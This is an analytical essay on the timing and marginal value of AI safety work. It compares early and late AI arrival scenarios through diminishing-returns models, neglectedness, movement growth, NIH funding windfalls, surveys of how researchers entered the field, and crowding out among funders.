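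Once a field's annual work stops growing, the gain from an early boost is a fixed amount of work, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as work continues. If annual work grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year and then abruptly levels off, a 1% boost brings the growth forward by a tenth of a year. When growth stops, the field has done the equivalent of ten years' work at its final rate, so the extra tenth of a year's work is 1% of the total. Ten years later the total has doubled, and the gain is 0.5% of it. After twenty years it is about 0.33%.

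This can reverse the ranking a second time. If the deadline in S comes while the field is still growing, but the deadline in L comes twenty years after growth stops, an extra unit on L is worth a third of what the second model gives. The result then changes from 0.66 to about 2, which favours S. In this example, L loses its advantage if the field stops growing just over five years before L's deadline.

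Tomasik makes the same point with an example in which wealth starts at 1, grows through 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, and then stays at 50 for the remaining fifteen periods. Starting one period further along doubles wealth in the first period, which looks like a 100% return, but it raises the sum over all periods only from 884 to 933, or about 5.5%. If everything ended after the fifth period, the same head start would raise the sum from 28 to 51. He therefore thinks haste matters much more if advanced AI arrives while the growth curve is still steep. He also quotes Ord's comment that if only four people would ever be interested in an idea, one could convince them all early on or later.

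There is some evidence that growth slows within a few decades. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a post written nine years after Wage's argument, reports that the effective altruism movement grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but by only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. Its author had seen similar patterns in AI safety. Growth had slowed but not stopped, and Forethought finds it not implausible that the movement's resources will keep growing by something like 10–25% a year for another decade or two. But the slowdown is evidence against assuming constant exponential growth over the fifty years or more that L may involve.

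A plateau limits the effect of early work only if early work can't change the plateau's height. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people is on course to reach one million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 new members, a month's growth, but put off 1% of the people who would eventually have joined. The movement seems to gain at its current size, but it is 10,000 people smaller at the plateau. Cotton-Barratt calculates that within twenty years of reaching the plateau, it has lost more than twice as much work as the stunt produced. Early work can also raise the plateau. If it makes a field permanently 1% larger, it adds 1% to all the work done after the field levels off, which is close to what the second model assumes.

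### Between the two models

Cotton-Barratt's view that the truth lies between the two models is plausible as long as work today leads to some later work, but less than a proportional amount. If work today mostly displaced later work, g would be negative and the truth would lie outside the range between the models.

He also concludes that people working on L should choose what to do largely by how much further work it will attract. The combined formula supports this. With totals of 5 and 50, when feedback is just strong enough to make a unit of work on L as valuable as one on S, about 85% of the value of the unit on L comes from the work it induces, compared with about half for the unit on S. If feedback is weaker, work on S is the better choice, and if it is stronger, an even larger share of the value of work on L comes from attracting others.

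Research can also attract people to a problem, so not everyone concerned with later AI needs to switch from research to recruiting. In his article on movements, Cotton-Barratt argues that attention to existential risk grows slowly partly because there is so little credible direct work on it. A research project that clearly shows how people can help may therefore be one of the best ways to attract them. He thinks this is probably a better reason to choose a project than the size of its direct short-term effect.

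## How much depends on how fast returns diminish?

Both rankings so far assume logarithmic returns, under which doubling the total work on a problem halves the value of one more unit. At the end of his appendix, Cotton-Barratt warns that his models' results depend quite a bit on this assumption. He doesn't try other rates of diminishing returns, but doing so is easy.

Suppose the marginal value of work is proportional to r^(−η), where r is total work and η, the returns exponent, sets how fast returns diminish. If η is 0, every unit of work is worth the same. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic. If η is 2, doubling total work cuts the value of another unit to a quarter.

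### Both models at other rates

If later work is fixed, an extra unit adds only its own relevance, n, to the total. The comparison between early AI (S) and later AI (L) becomes

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]^η

With the median estimates from 2015, this is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^η, or 0.33 × 10^η.

If work today raises later work in proportion, one unit turns into r/h units by the deadline. Each of these is worth r^(−η), so together they are worth r^(1−η)/h, and

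v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)] × [r(L)/r(S)]^(η−1)

With the medians, this equals 0.66 × 10^(η−1). Only the η = 1 row in the table comes from the 2015 report; the other rows are illustrations.

| Returns exponent (η) | Doubling total work divides the value of another unit by | v(S)/v(L) if later work is fixed | v(S)/v(L) if it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
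| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 33 | 6.6 |

Whether work attracts more work changes the ranking of L and S only if η is between about 0.48 and 1.18, a fairly narrow range that includes the logarithmic case. Below that range both models favour L, and above it both favour S. Switching from one model to the other changes the result by a factor of five at any η, and so does changing η by 0.7.

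The exponent η matters this much because it acts on total work, the factor on which S and L differ most. Someone who accepts the lowest estimate, that L will receive only 1.4 times as much work as S, can almost ignore the exponent. At that ratio, with later work fixed and the other medians unchanged, η would have to exceed 3.3 for S to come out ahead.

In the second model, the value of an extra unit of work today depends on the deadline unless η = 1. If a field's total work doubles every ten years, as in the earlier example, delaying the deadline by twenty years makes that unit twice as valuable when η is 0.5 and a quarter as valuable when η is 2.

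The case for starting early holds up better across values of η than the ranking of S and L does. In the second model, a unit done now is worth more than a unit done in ten years by the same factor at any η, because both count toward the same total at the deadline. In the first model's earlier example, with an 18% chance of S, an 82% chance of L, and totals of 100 and 1,000 units, a fully relevant unit done now is worth 1.2 times as much as one done after the soon period if η is 0, 3.2 times as much if η is 1, and 23 times as much if η is 2.

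Nearsightedness can still reverse this, but less easily when η is higher. Suppose present work is 1.5 times as relevant to S as to L. For a unit of present work to match a unit done close to the later deadline, its relevance to L has to be about 0.49 if η is 0.5, 0.23 if η is 1, and 0.03 if η is 2. Nearsightedness is therefore a strong reason to wait only when returns diminish slowly.

### Estimates of the exponent

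Nobody seems to have measured η for a single problem with a deadline. The closest evidence is about whole fields, and much of it suggests a value near 1.

In a theoretical companion to his article on research fields, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many problems, whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude and have little to do with their benefits. Each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about as many problems, and so about as much benefit, as the one before, but takes ten times as much work. Returns are therefore logarithmic if people solve the easiest problems first. He gets roughly the same result if people also know the benefits and start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the work required.

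Returns diminish more slowly if people know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, because each solved problem leaves more effort for those that remain. In Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet example of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal value of work falls by a factor of about 1.4 when work increases from 1,000 to 2,000 units, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the marginal value falls by a factor of 1.9, which corresponds to an η of about 0.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that real fields behave this way, since more work on a field often seems to raise more questions than it answers.

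The square-root pattern in young fields, mentioned earlier, also corresponds to an η of 0.5. With fixed later work, S and L would then be almost exactly equal. Roland Wagner-Döbler found the pattern by comparing the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and Cotton-Barratt notes that it is unclear how well this tracks progress. A field that is young today may be mature by a late deadline, so the slower rate might apply to S but not to L.

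Jones's equation for research progress gives logarithmic returns too, if researchers working at the same time don't make each other less productive (λ = 1). Once a field has done much more research than it started with, each doubling of its total research multiplies the level of the technology by about the same factor. The exponent β determines how large that factor is, but if we measure progress in percentage improvements, η is 1 for any positive β. Each percentage improvement in AI safety may not reduce the risk by the same amount, however.

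*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, concludes that returns are roughly logarithmic. Its evidence is that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grows roughly exponentially. But if this is a percentage of the conjectures still open, returns diminish somewhat faster than logarithmically. For example, if mathematicians prove 1% of the open conjectures a year and total work grows by 4% a year, η is 1.25, which is just high enough for both models to favour S.

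With the thick-tailed Pareto distribution of difficulty from the first section, η is 1 + α, which is always above 1.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy used a lower η of 0.375 to model returns at the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2021, though it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. Both models would favour L at 0.375. The post shows that η is 1/α if the cost-effectiveness of spending opportunities follows a Pareto distribution with tail index α and funders take the best opportunities first. This α describes how good the opportunities are and isn't interchangeable with the α in the previous paragraph, which describes how hard one problem is.

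In the comments, Cotton-Barratt said he was still drawn to logarithmic returns for modelling how hard it is to find important research breakthroughs. He thought the Pareto model might suit research funding better, because there could be many opportunities to fund mediocre research. That seems right, and it makes the GiveWell figure weak evidence about AI safety. But a foundation with a lot of money and few good applicants may face similar returns.

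### When a problem needs a minimum of work

A single η can't describe some problems, because their returns rise before they fall. A commenter on the post about tractability gives the example of COVID vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. Yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have created an appreciable chance of vaccinating the world, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The commenter adds that early work is often valuable because it spurs later spending, but not in this case, since far more than $2 million was going to be spent anyway.

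To see how this affects the choice between research and recruiting, suppose a problem takes exactly 1,000 units of work and any less achieves nothing. We have 100 units to spend. We can do 100 units of research, or we can try to recruit others, with an even chance of attracting 500 units of later work and an even chance of attracting none. The gain in the chance of success depends on how much other people will do anyway:

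| Work others will do anyway | Gain from 100 units of research | Gain from recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 50 points |
| 950 | 100 points | 50 points |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

If others will do 600 units, research is useless because it leaves the total at 700, so present effort is valuable only for the work it might attract. The average amount attracted is a poor measure of that value. Recruiting brings in 250 units on average, but a guaranteed 250 would leave the total at 850 and achieve nothing. A gamble that might bring in enough work is therefore better than a safe plan that is sure to fall short.

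We rarely know where the threshold is. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) argues that even if money becomes useless to a charity beyond some sharp limit, a donor who is unsure where the limit lies should expect returns to decline smoothly. Uncertainty about a minimum also smooths the returns curve, but the curve may not decline from the start.

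Suppose our beliefs about the difficulty form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with median M and standard deviation σ in natural logarithms. The value of another unit is proportional to the probability density of the difficulty at r, and the exponent at that point is

η = 1 + ln(r/M)/σ²

Returns are logarithmic exactly when total work equals the median difficulty, M. They diminish more slowly when total work is below M and faster when it is above M. If we are about two-thirds confident that the difficulty is within a factor of three of M, then η is negative until total work reaches about 30% of M, so each unit of work up to that point makes the next one more valuable.

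S and L can therefore lie on different parts of the same curve. The next table uses the same median estimates, sets total work at 100 units for S and 1,000 for L, and assumes that S and L are equally difficult. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Median difficulty | Range that holds about two-thirds of our belief | v(S)/v(L) if later work is fixed | v(S)/v(L) if it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
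| 100 units | within a factor of 3 | 30 | 5.9 |
| 100 units | within a factor of 10 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 units | within a factor of 10 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 units | within a factor of 3 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

If we are fairly confident that the problem takes about 100 units, other people will probably solve it without us in L, so extra work matters mainly in S. If we are fairly confident that it takes about 1,000, we will probably miss an early deadline whatever we do, so extra work matters mainly in L. Asking people how hard they think the problem is, and how sure they are, might therefore help more to settle the ranking than asking them for η, which few will have an opinion about.

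### Averaging over uncertain totals

We also don't know how much work other people will do, so the 2015 report recommends averaging 1/r. For other values of the exponent η, we would average r^(−η) if later work is fixed and r^(1−η) if it rises in proportion.

Suppose S will receive 100 units of work, while L is equally likely to receive 200 or 1,800. The average for L is 1,000, ten times the total for S, just as in the median estimates. Putting that average into the formulas gives the results in the first table of this section. Averaging properly gives:

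| Returns exponent (η) | v(S)/v(L) if later work is fixed | v(S)/v(L) if it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

At η = 2 and with fixed later work, the advantage of S shrinks from 33 to 2.6. About 99% of the value of a unit on L now comes from the chance that L receives only 200 units. The faster returns diminish, the more the result depends on the case where few other people work on L. Uncertainty about total work therefore limits how strongly a high exponent can favour S, and at η = 2 it almost eliminates the difference between the models.

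If total work on S were proportionally as uncertain as total work on L, say 20 or 180 units with equal probability, the original figures would apply again. The advantage of S shrinks only because total work on L is proportionally more uncertain.

### The neglectedness factor

Many people who choose between causes already use an argument about diminishing returns, usually without an explicit exponent. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares problems by scale, neglectedness, solvability and personal fit. Others call the first three importance, neglectedness and tractability, or ITN. In the formal version, the good that an extra dollar does is the product of these three factors. Scale is the benefit of solving one more percent of the problem, solvability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more resources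 would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources.

If a problem already has R dollars, an extra dollar increases its resources by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R. 80,000 Hours justifies this factor by diminishing returns, meaning that fewer easy opportunities remain as more effort goes into a problem.

The formula is true at any η, because its factors cancel to leave the good done per extra dollar. The assumption about returns matters when people estimate the factors separately. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that 80,000 Hours redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Treating this percentage as independent of R assumes logarithmic returns. With exponent η, the percentage is proportional to R^(1−η). If η is 0.5, a problem with 100 times the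 resources is 10 times as solvable, which offsets much of its disadvantage in neglectedness.

If η is 0, the disadvantage disappears. The post on tractability gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each extra dollar pays for removing about the same amount until the pile is gone. It recommends ignoring neglectedness in such cases. For problems with logarithmic returns, however, it argues that tractability varies by a factor of only about 100. Its baseline is a problem where each doubling of resources adds a 10% chance of success. One doubling would solve a problem ten times easier, while a problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Most soluble problems, according to the post, aren't that hard. If this is right, comparisons between problems depend mostly on scale and neglectedness, and an error in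 η matters more.

*Against neglectedness* argues that the neglectedness factor ignores how steeply returns diminish. It proposes estimating that rate from each field's history instead. Its author also doubts that people take the easy parts first. Of 76 animal charities on a UK list, the author counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which the author expects most readers to consider by far the most important near-term issue in that area. If people choose this badly, good opportunities remain even in crowded fields, and returns there diminish more slowly than the theory predicts.

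The essay also objects that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to problems that bring almost no benefit until they are fully solved, such as eradicating a disease. Somebody has to do all the work, and every part of it is equally necessary. That holds if we know how much work the problem needs and expect people to finish it. But Cotton-Barratt's derivation of logarithmic returns also assumes an all-or-nothing problem, and gets diminishing returns from our ignorance of its difficulty. The objection is therefore much weaker when a problem has a deadline and we don't know how difficult it is.

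In the comments, 80,000 Hours suggests measuring a field's effective resources as funding^0.5 × talent^0.5. Under this measure, more funding makes an extra researcher more valuable if η is below 1 and less valuable if η is above 1. At η = 1, funding has no effect on the value of an extra researcher, which depends only on how many there already are, because the logarithm splits into separate terms for money and people. A later reply says that these problems probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change in 80,000 Hours' comparison but don't reverse the order.

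Very neglected problems may not fit the framework either. A commenter on the post about tractability, who had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, couldn't find any organisation working on it, so the first donors would have had nothing to fund. Money might create such organisations over time, but the commenter doubted that the returns would be logarithmic. The forum's entry on the *ITN framework* describes a more general approach, in which Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how the work already done affects the value of additional work. This approach also covers constant and increasing returns.

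Another weakness of the neglectedness factor is that it assumes an extra dollar raises R by exactly one dollar, with nobody else giving more or less because of it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that, even with diminishing returns, neglectedness is a weak guide when other funders are well informed, fairly rational and share our values, because they may have had good reasons to ignore a problem. The post recommends looking instead for causes of neglect, such as a problem mattering more by our values than by theirs.

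For a risk with a deadline, we also have to decide which resources R should include. With logarithmic returns, we should divide by the work to date, h, if work today raises later work in proportion, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. If later work is fixed, we should divide by total work, r. Someone who assumes fixed later work but divides by h would get 0.22 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.99, instead of the 3.3 they would get using r, and conclude that work on S and L is about equally valuable.

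## How could work today bring about more work later, and does it?

Whether we should divide by the work to date or by total work depends on how much later work a unit of work today brings about. People working on a problem now can recruit others, raise and invest money, train newcomers, make the subject respectable to academics, publish results that others build on, or split a vague problem into parts that many can tackle. Some of these activities add to the hours people later spend on the problem, while others mainly make those hours more useful.

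### More work or better work

Ord's 2014 essay lists four effects that can make early labour more valuable, which he calls course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. Only growth is defined by an increase in later labour.

Course setting means finding out that we are heading in the wrong direction and changing direction. His example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be building up people and resources it could use against any risk. The sooner the movement changes direction, the less effort it wastes, but the number of people in it may stay the same. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, course setting makes later work more relevant.

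Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, as long as they need little upkeep. Examples include a degree, better time management and political influence. These mostly improve the quality of later work, but Ord also includes lowering the risk that a movement collapses, which increases the expected amount of later work. For example, if a field will do 1,000 researcher-years of work unless it collapses first, and the chance of collapse is 10%, removing that risk adds 100 researcher-years on average.

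When the steps of a problem must be done in order, finishing an early step lets others start the next one sooner, but it doesn't add to the hours anyone else works.

The following table applies these categories to the six routes, some of which he doesn't discuss.

| Route | Category | Does it add hours of later work? | Does it make later hours more useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting people | Growth | Yes | Not in itself, and it may dilute the field |
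| Raising and investing money | Growth | Yes, if the money pays for labour | Not in itself |
| Training | Self-improvement | Only if it brings people in or keeps them | Yes |
| Academic credibility | Growth | Yes, if mainstream researchers join | Possibly |
| Results others can build on | Course setting or serial depth, sometimes growth | Sometimes | Yes |
| Splitting a problem into parts | Serial depth, sometimes growth | Only if people were waiting for a part they could do | Yes |

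Investing money is the slowest of these ways to get more work done later. In Ord's example, someone works for an hour, invests the pay, and can buy twice as much labour two or three decades later, a real return of about 2.3–3.5% a year. Fundraising can bring faster growth, but probably only until the fundraisers have used up a significant fraction of the easy opportunities.

Recruiting can bring even faster growth, though he warns against growing as quickly as possible. A movement that takes in many people at once may change its core values or become more likely to collapse. The hours of work would increase at first, but they might be worth less, or stop.

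The last two routes in the table are harder to classify. A newcomer to "make advanced AI safe" has very little to start on. If somebody breaks the problem into questions that a doctoral student could answer in a year, students looking for a thesis topic can join and add to the total amount of work. Existing researchers can also divide the questions between them, but that doesn't add to the total.

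Results seem to have brought more people into quantum computing. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) dates the first references to the subject to the late 1960s and 1970s. For more than twenty years, few people worked on it. The field grew quickly in the mid-1990s, when Shor and Grover published algorithms for tasks that a quantum computer could do better than an ordinary one, and experimenters built the first simple quantum computers. According to Bettencourt and colleagues, these discoveries opened the field to people with a wide range of expertise.

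### Does research attract people better than talk?

Ord preferred to leave most research on specific risks for later, but he accepted that some early research might be necessary for growth. It could give the subject enough academic credibility to attract a lot of mainstream attention and help with fundraising, since it is hard to keep a movement going if everything stays abstract for a long time.

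A commenter on the essay went further, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who are interested in that research, whereas people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. The commenter also thought that concrete research teaches things that no amount of theorising would, and that a movement should use its people while it has them, because it might disband or they might lose interest.

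This fits Cotton-Barratt's view that credible research helps a movement grow, but it doesn't show how many people a typical paper brings in. Most papers in any field probably bring in nobody, and a talented organiser may do better by running events than by writing another paper.

In January 2026, a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers whether the community should have invested more in growth at the expense of research over the past decade. One reader who agreed wrote that the community still lacks the talent and power needed for big problems, and that people had repeatedly taken energy and resources away from things that were growing well.

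### A hundred hours from one

Ord thought that an extra hour of early movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of labour later. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. One hour would have to grow by about 16.6% a year to become a hundred in 30 years, about 20% a year to do so in 25 years, and about 58% a year to do so in 10.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that effective altruist funding grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, funding would grow a hundredfold in less than 15 years. But six years of 37% growth multiplies funding by only 6.6, and there is little reason to expect another 24 years of it. Center on Long-Term Risk names the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders, and the FTX exchange, whose founders funded the foundation, went bankrupt in November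 2022. Funding can also grow because a few donors get richer, which may have nothing to do with anyone's earlier work. The effective altruism movement itself was growing by roughly 10% a year by 2018–2020, and at that rate an hour of work would become about 17 hours in 30 years.

An hour of work today can also lead to a hundred hours later without compounding. Suppose someone spends 100 hours on conversations and events, and as a result one student works on the problem for five years, at 2,000 hours a year. That is 10,000 hours of work, or a hundred for each hour of recruiting, even if the student never recruits anybody else. If the student had an 80% chance of joining anyway, they would have to stay for 25 years for the recruiting to add as many hours on average.

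This makes the figure more believable for a good recruiter than the growth rate alone suggests. It also shows that we would need to measure how many of the people who joined after talking to the recruiter would have joined anyway. The result depends mostly on that number, although the total who joined is easier to count.

### Two fields with the same growth curve

The same difficulty arises for whole fields. Suppose a field has done 100 units of work and its total grows at a continuous rate of 15% a year. After 20 years the total is about 2,009 units, because e^(0.15 × 20) is about 20.09.

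As with the headcounts for AI safety, the curve would look the same whether past work or outside events drove all of this growth.

If past work drives the growth, adding one unit at the start means that 101 units grow into about 2,029, so the extra unit becomes 20. If outside events drive it, the total is about 2,010, and the extra unit remains one unit. The first case is full proportional feedback and the second is fixed later work. No amount of data on the size of the field could distinguish the two cases.

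Most fields probably lie somewhere in between. If past work drives a constant share s of the growth, and outside events drive the rest, an extra unit becomes e^(s × f × T) units after T years of growth at rate f. For the same field:

| Share of growth that past work drives | What one extra unit becomes after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| 75% | 9.5 |
| 100% | 20.1 |

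The amount of later work that an extra unit induces isn't proportional to the share of growth that past work drives. When that share is half, an extra unit induces about 3.5 further units, only 18% of what it would induce if past work drove all the growth. But 3.5 is slightly more than the three or so units that work on later AI (L) needed in the earlier example to overtake work on early AI (S). So we don't need to know the share exactly, only whether it is closer to a quarter or three quarters.

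To find out whether early work leads to more later work, we need cases where the amount of early work changed for a reason unrelated to the field's prospects, because a promising field will tend to have more of both even if neither caused the other.

### Contagion models of scientific fields

Bettencourt and colleagues model the spread of a new scientific idea much like the spread of a disease. People who might take up the idea are "susceptible". Contact with someone who already publishes on it makes them "exposed", a stage that represents a period of training. They then start publishing on it and can pass it on to others, until they stop.

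They fitted this model to the number of authors over time in six fields: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. It fitted all six very well. The estimated training period ranged from 1.4 to 5 years. The reproductive number, which is the average number of people each active author passes the idea on to, ranged from about 1.9 for prions to 64 for inflation.

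The model's good fit is weak evidence that early work attracts a great deal of later work, as reproductive numbers this high would imply if taken literally. The fit is weak evidence because the model has up to nine adjustable numbers, four for the starting populations and five for the rates, and it only has to match smooth curves of cumulative totals.

Research on H5N1 bird flu, for example, began in earnest after doctors identified the first human cases in Hong Kong in 1997, and larger outbreaks later brought in many more researchers. The contagion model still fits, with a reproductive number of 2.4. But if one of the early researchers had chosen another topic, most of the later researchers would presumably have come anyway, because the outbreaks would still have happened.

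Outside events mattered in other fields too. Public alarm over mad cow disease raised the profile of prion research. Inflation and cosmic strings were rival explanations of the structure of the universe. After new measurements favoured inflation, more authors took it up and fewer new authors turned to cosmic strings. For quantum computing, the researchers got a good fit by assuming that the supply of potential recruits started growing only in 1990, so the model doesn't explain why the field took off when it did.

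The estimate of 64 for inflation is especially doubtful. The number of authors in that field grew almost linearly for more than twenty years, and Bettencourt and colleagues note that their fit depends more on how fast the supply of potential authors grows than on the contact rate.

Even if the model is right, it doesn't imply full feedback. In the best fits for bird flu, prions and cosmic strings, a constant number of potential researchers arrives each year, between about 140 and 470, however large the field is. An extra early author can reach these people sooner but can't increase their number, so the effect is mostly on timing, as with a plateau. The paper suggests an extended model in which a larger field also increases the supply of potential researchers. According to the paper, data such as records of doctoral theses would help show whether a field grows mainly by recruiting new people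 or by converting researchers already available.

The study also found that productivity changes as fields grow. In carbon nanotubes, the number of new papers each year rises with the number of new authors to the power of 1.32, so twice as many new authors go with about 2.5 times as many papers. For prions the exponent is 0.78, so twice as many new authors go with only about 1.7 times as many papers. Recruiting can therefore raise or lower output per person. But a count of papers is a poor measure of progress, and the study suggests that heavy funding and media attention may have contributed to the high exponents in nanotechnology.

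### Windfalls in medical research

Grants by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provide better evidence of cause. An earlier study had shown that firms use much of the research the NIH pays for. Of 365,380 grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, 8.4% directly produced patents and 30.8% produced research that private patents cited, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy. But a citation doesn't show that the firm would have done less without the grant. It might have found the same information elsewhere, or done the research itself.

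Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. Committees score the applications for NIH grants, and each institute within the NIH generally funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good. If 20 of a research area's applications fall close to the cut-off, we would expect about 10 to be funded. If 13 are funded, the area has received three extra grants, mostly by luck.

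They compared these windfalls with later patents by private firms, using 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. An extra $10 million of public funding led to about 2.7 more private patents in related areas, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. This count includes related patents that didn't cite the funded research. The increase would have been zero if public money had only displaced private research that would have produced as many patents.

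Their checks support the claim that the windfalls were close to random. Windfalls in the year before or after didn't predict an area's funding, and among funded grants close to the cut-off, better-ranked ones didn't produce significantly more papers or patents. But the estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.4 patents.

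The study has two larger limitations for this question. One is that it measures patents, which depend on productivity as well as the amount of work. As Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, patents could rise even if firms spent less on research, because public research might help them choose better projects. The NIH might also train scientists who then go to work for firms, which would be closer to crowding in. We can't tell from the total number of patents which of these happened.

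The other is that windfalls come as a surprise. Some scientists enter a field because they expect money there, but they can't respond to a windfall in advance. The design therefore leaves out part of the attraction that early funding might have. A simpler comparison, which includes expected changes in funding, gives 3.6 patents instead of 2.7. The difference might reflect this attraction, or it might arise because promising areas get both more public money and more patents. Both estimates are uncertain enough that it might also be chance.

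More than half of the extra patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the NIH had funded research on. If results about one disease are this useful for others, research aimed at early AI could well help people who later work on AI that arrives after 2035, whereas Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work on S and work on L don't affect each other. Medicine is a favourable case, however, because firms can make much more money from a new drug than from reducing an existential risk.

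### How people entered AI safety

For AI safety, the evidence comes mostly from asking people why they joined. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The team asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers, without giving them a list to choose from.

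A quarter of the respondents named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Bergal takes this as evidence that changing people's careers on purpose is quite feasible, and argues that many recent hires at AI safety organisations would have more impact if they worked on recruiting and training others instead.

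She also gives reasons for caution. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. The funder ran the survey, so respondents may have been thinking of programmes it funded. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

This kind of sampling can distort the results a lot. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a former employee of AI Safety Support estimated from the timing of responses that half the respondents to that organisation's survey came from the audience of one video-maker, Rob Miles. That sample would probably make videos look more important than they are.

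Even a perfect sample of people in the field would leave out those who attended the same events but never joined, and those whom the events put off. It also wouldn't show what the people who joined would have done otherwise. Some of the accounts that Bergal collected suggest how much this matters. The founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said that it definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. But a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought that knowing people in Oxford who already took AI safety seriously had maybe sped her up by six months. Both might reasonably list these among their top four influences. Yet a programme that starts a 30-year career adds 60 times as much work as one that brings a career forward by six months.

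Some evidence from the survey suggests that talk attracts people better than research does, but it doesn't show that talk would have worked without research. Thirty-seven respondents named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, while only nine named Redwood Research, and seven of those nine mentioned its training courses. A student who joins through a university group may stay because the group can point to interesting papers and real jobs. Bergal herself notes that direct work can attract people by showing that there is something important to do.

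Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her that MATS and Redwood take different approaches to increasing the amount of safety research. He was very unsure which was better, but thought MATS had turned out at least competitive. That is a fairly strong statement from someone who chose the other approach, but it is only one person's judgement.

The accounts do suggest that recruiting can work quickly. One commenter on Bergal's post reported that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, which is faster than the 1.4 to 5 years of training in the contagion models. If that is typical, recruiting could add some work even before an early deadline. Another commenter expected that perhaps half the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If so, recruiting them would add hours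 of research but little progress, unless they did other work.

A training programme with more applicants than places could provide better evidence by choosing at random among the applicants close to its cut-off and asking all of them, five years later, what they were working on. The difference between those admitted and those rejected would show how much work the programme caused among such applicants, but not whether the people it admitted had taken jobs that somebody else would have done.

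## Can work today cause others to do less later?

If a newly trained researcher takes a job that somebody else would have done just as well, the field gains nobody, although the other person is free to do something else. Funders can also displace each other. Someone who plans to give to a problem in ten years may give less if other people have already paid for much of the work. Economists call this crowding out. Induced work, g, is then negative, and a unit of work done now adds less to the total than its own relevance.

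### Topping up to a preferred total

The economist Hal Varian built a well-known model of crowding out. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, set out a simple version of it and tested it in a laboratory. Two funders contribute to a public good, meaning something that benefits both of them whoever pays for it. A lower risk of catastrophe is an example. Each funder's payoff is

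wealth − own contribution + f(total contributions)

where f rises with the total, but more and more slowly. Economists call these preferences quasi-linear. They imply that the amount a funder wants people to spend on the problem doesn't depend on how rich the funder is.

A funder acting alone would keep giving until one more dollar brought only a dollar's worth of benefit. The total at that point is the funder's preferred total. If somebody else has already given part of it, the funder gives only the rest.

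Suppose a keen funder wants a problem to receive 120 units in total, and a lukewarm funder wants it to receive 100. The keen funder gives first.

| Keen funder gives now | Lukewarm funder gives later | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 |

Up to 100 units, each early unit removes one later unit, so g is −1 and the total stays the same. After that, there is no later giving left to remove, so each further unit raises the total by one.

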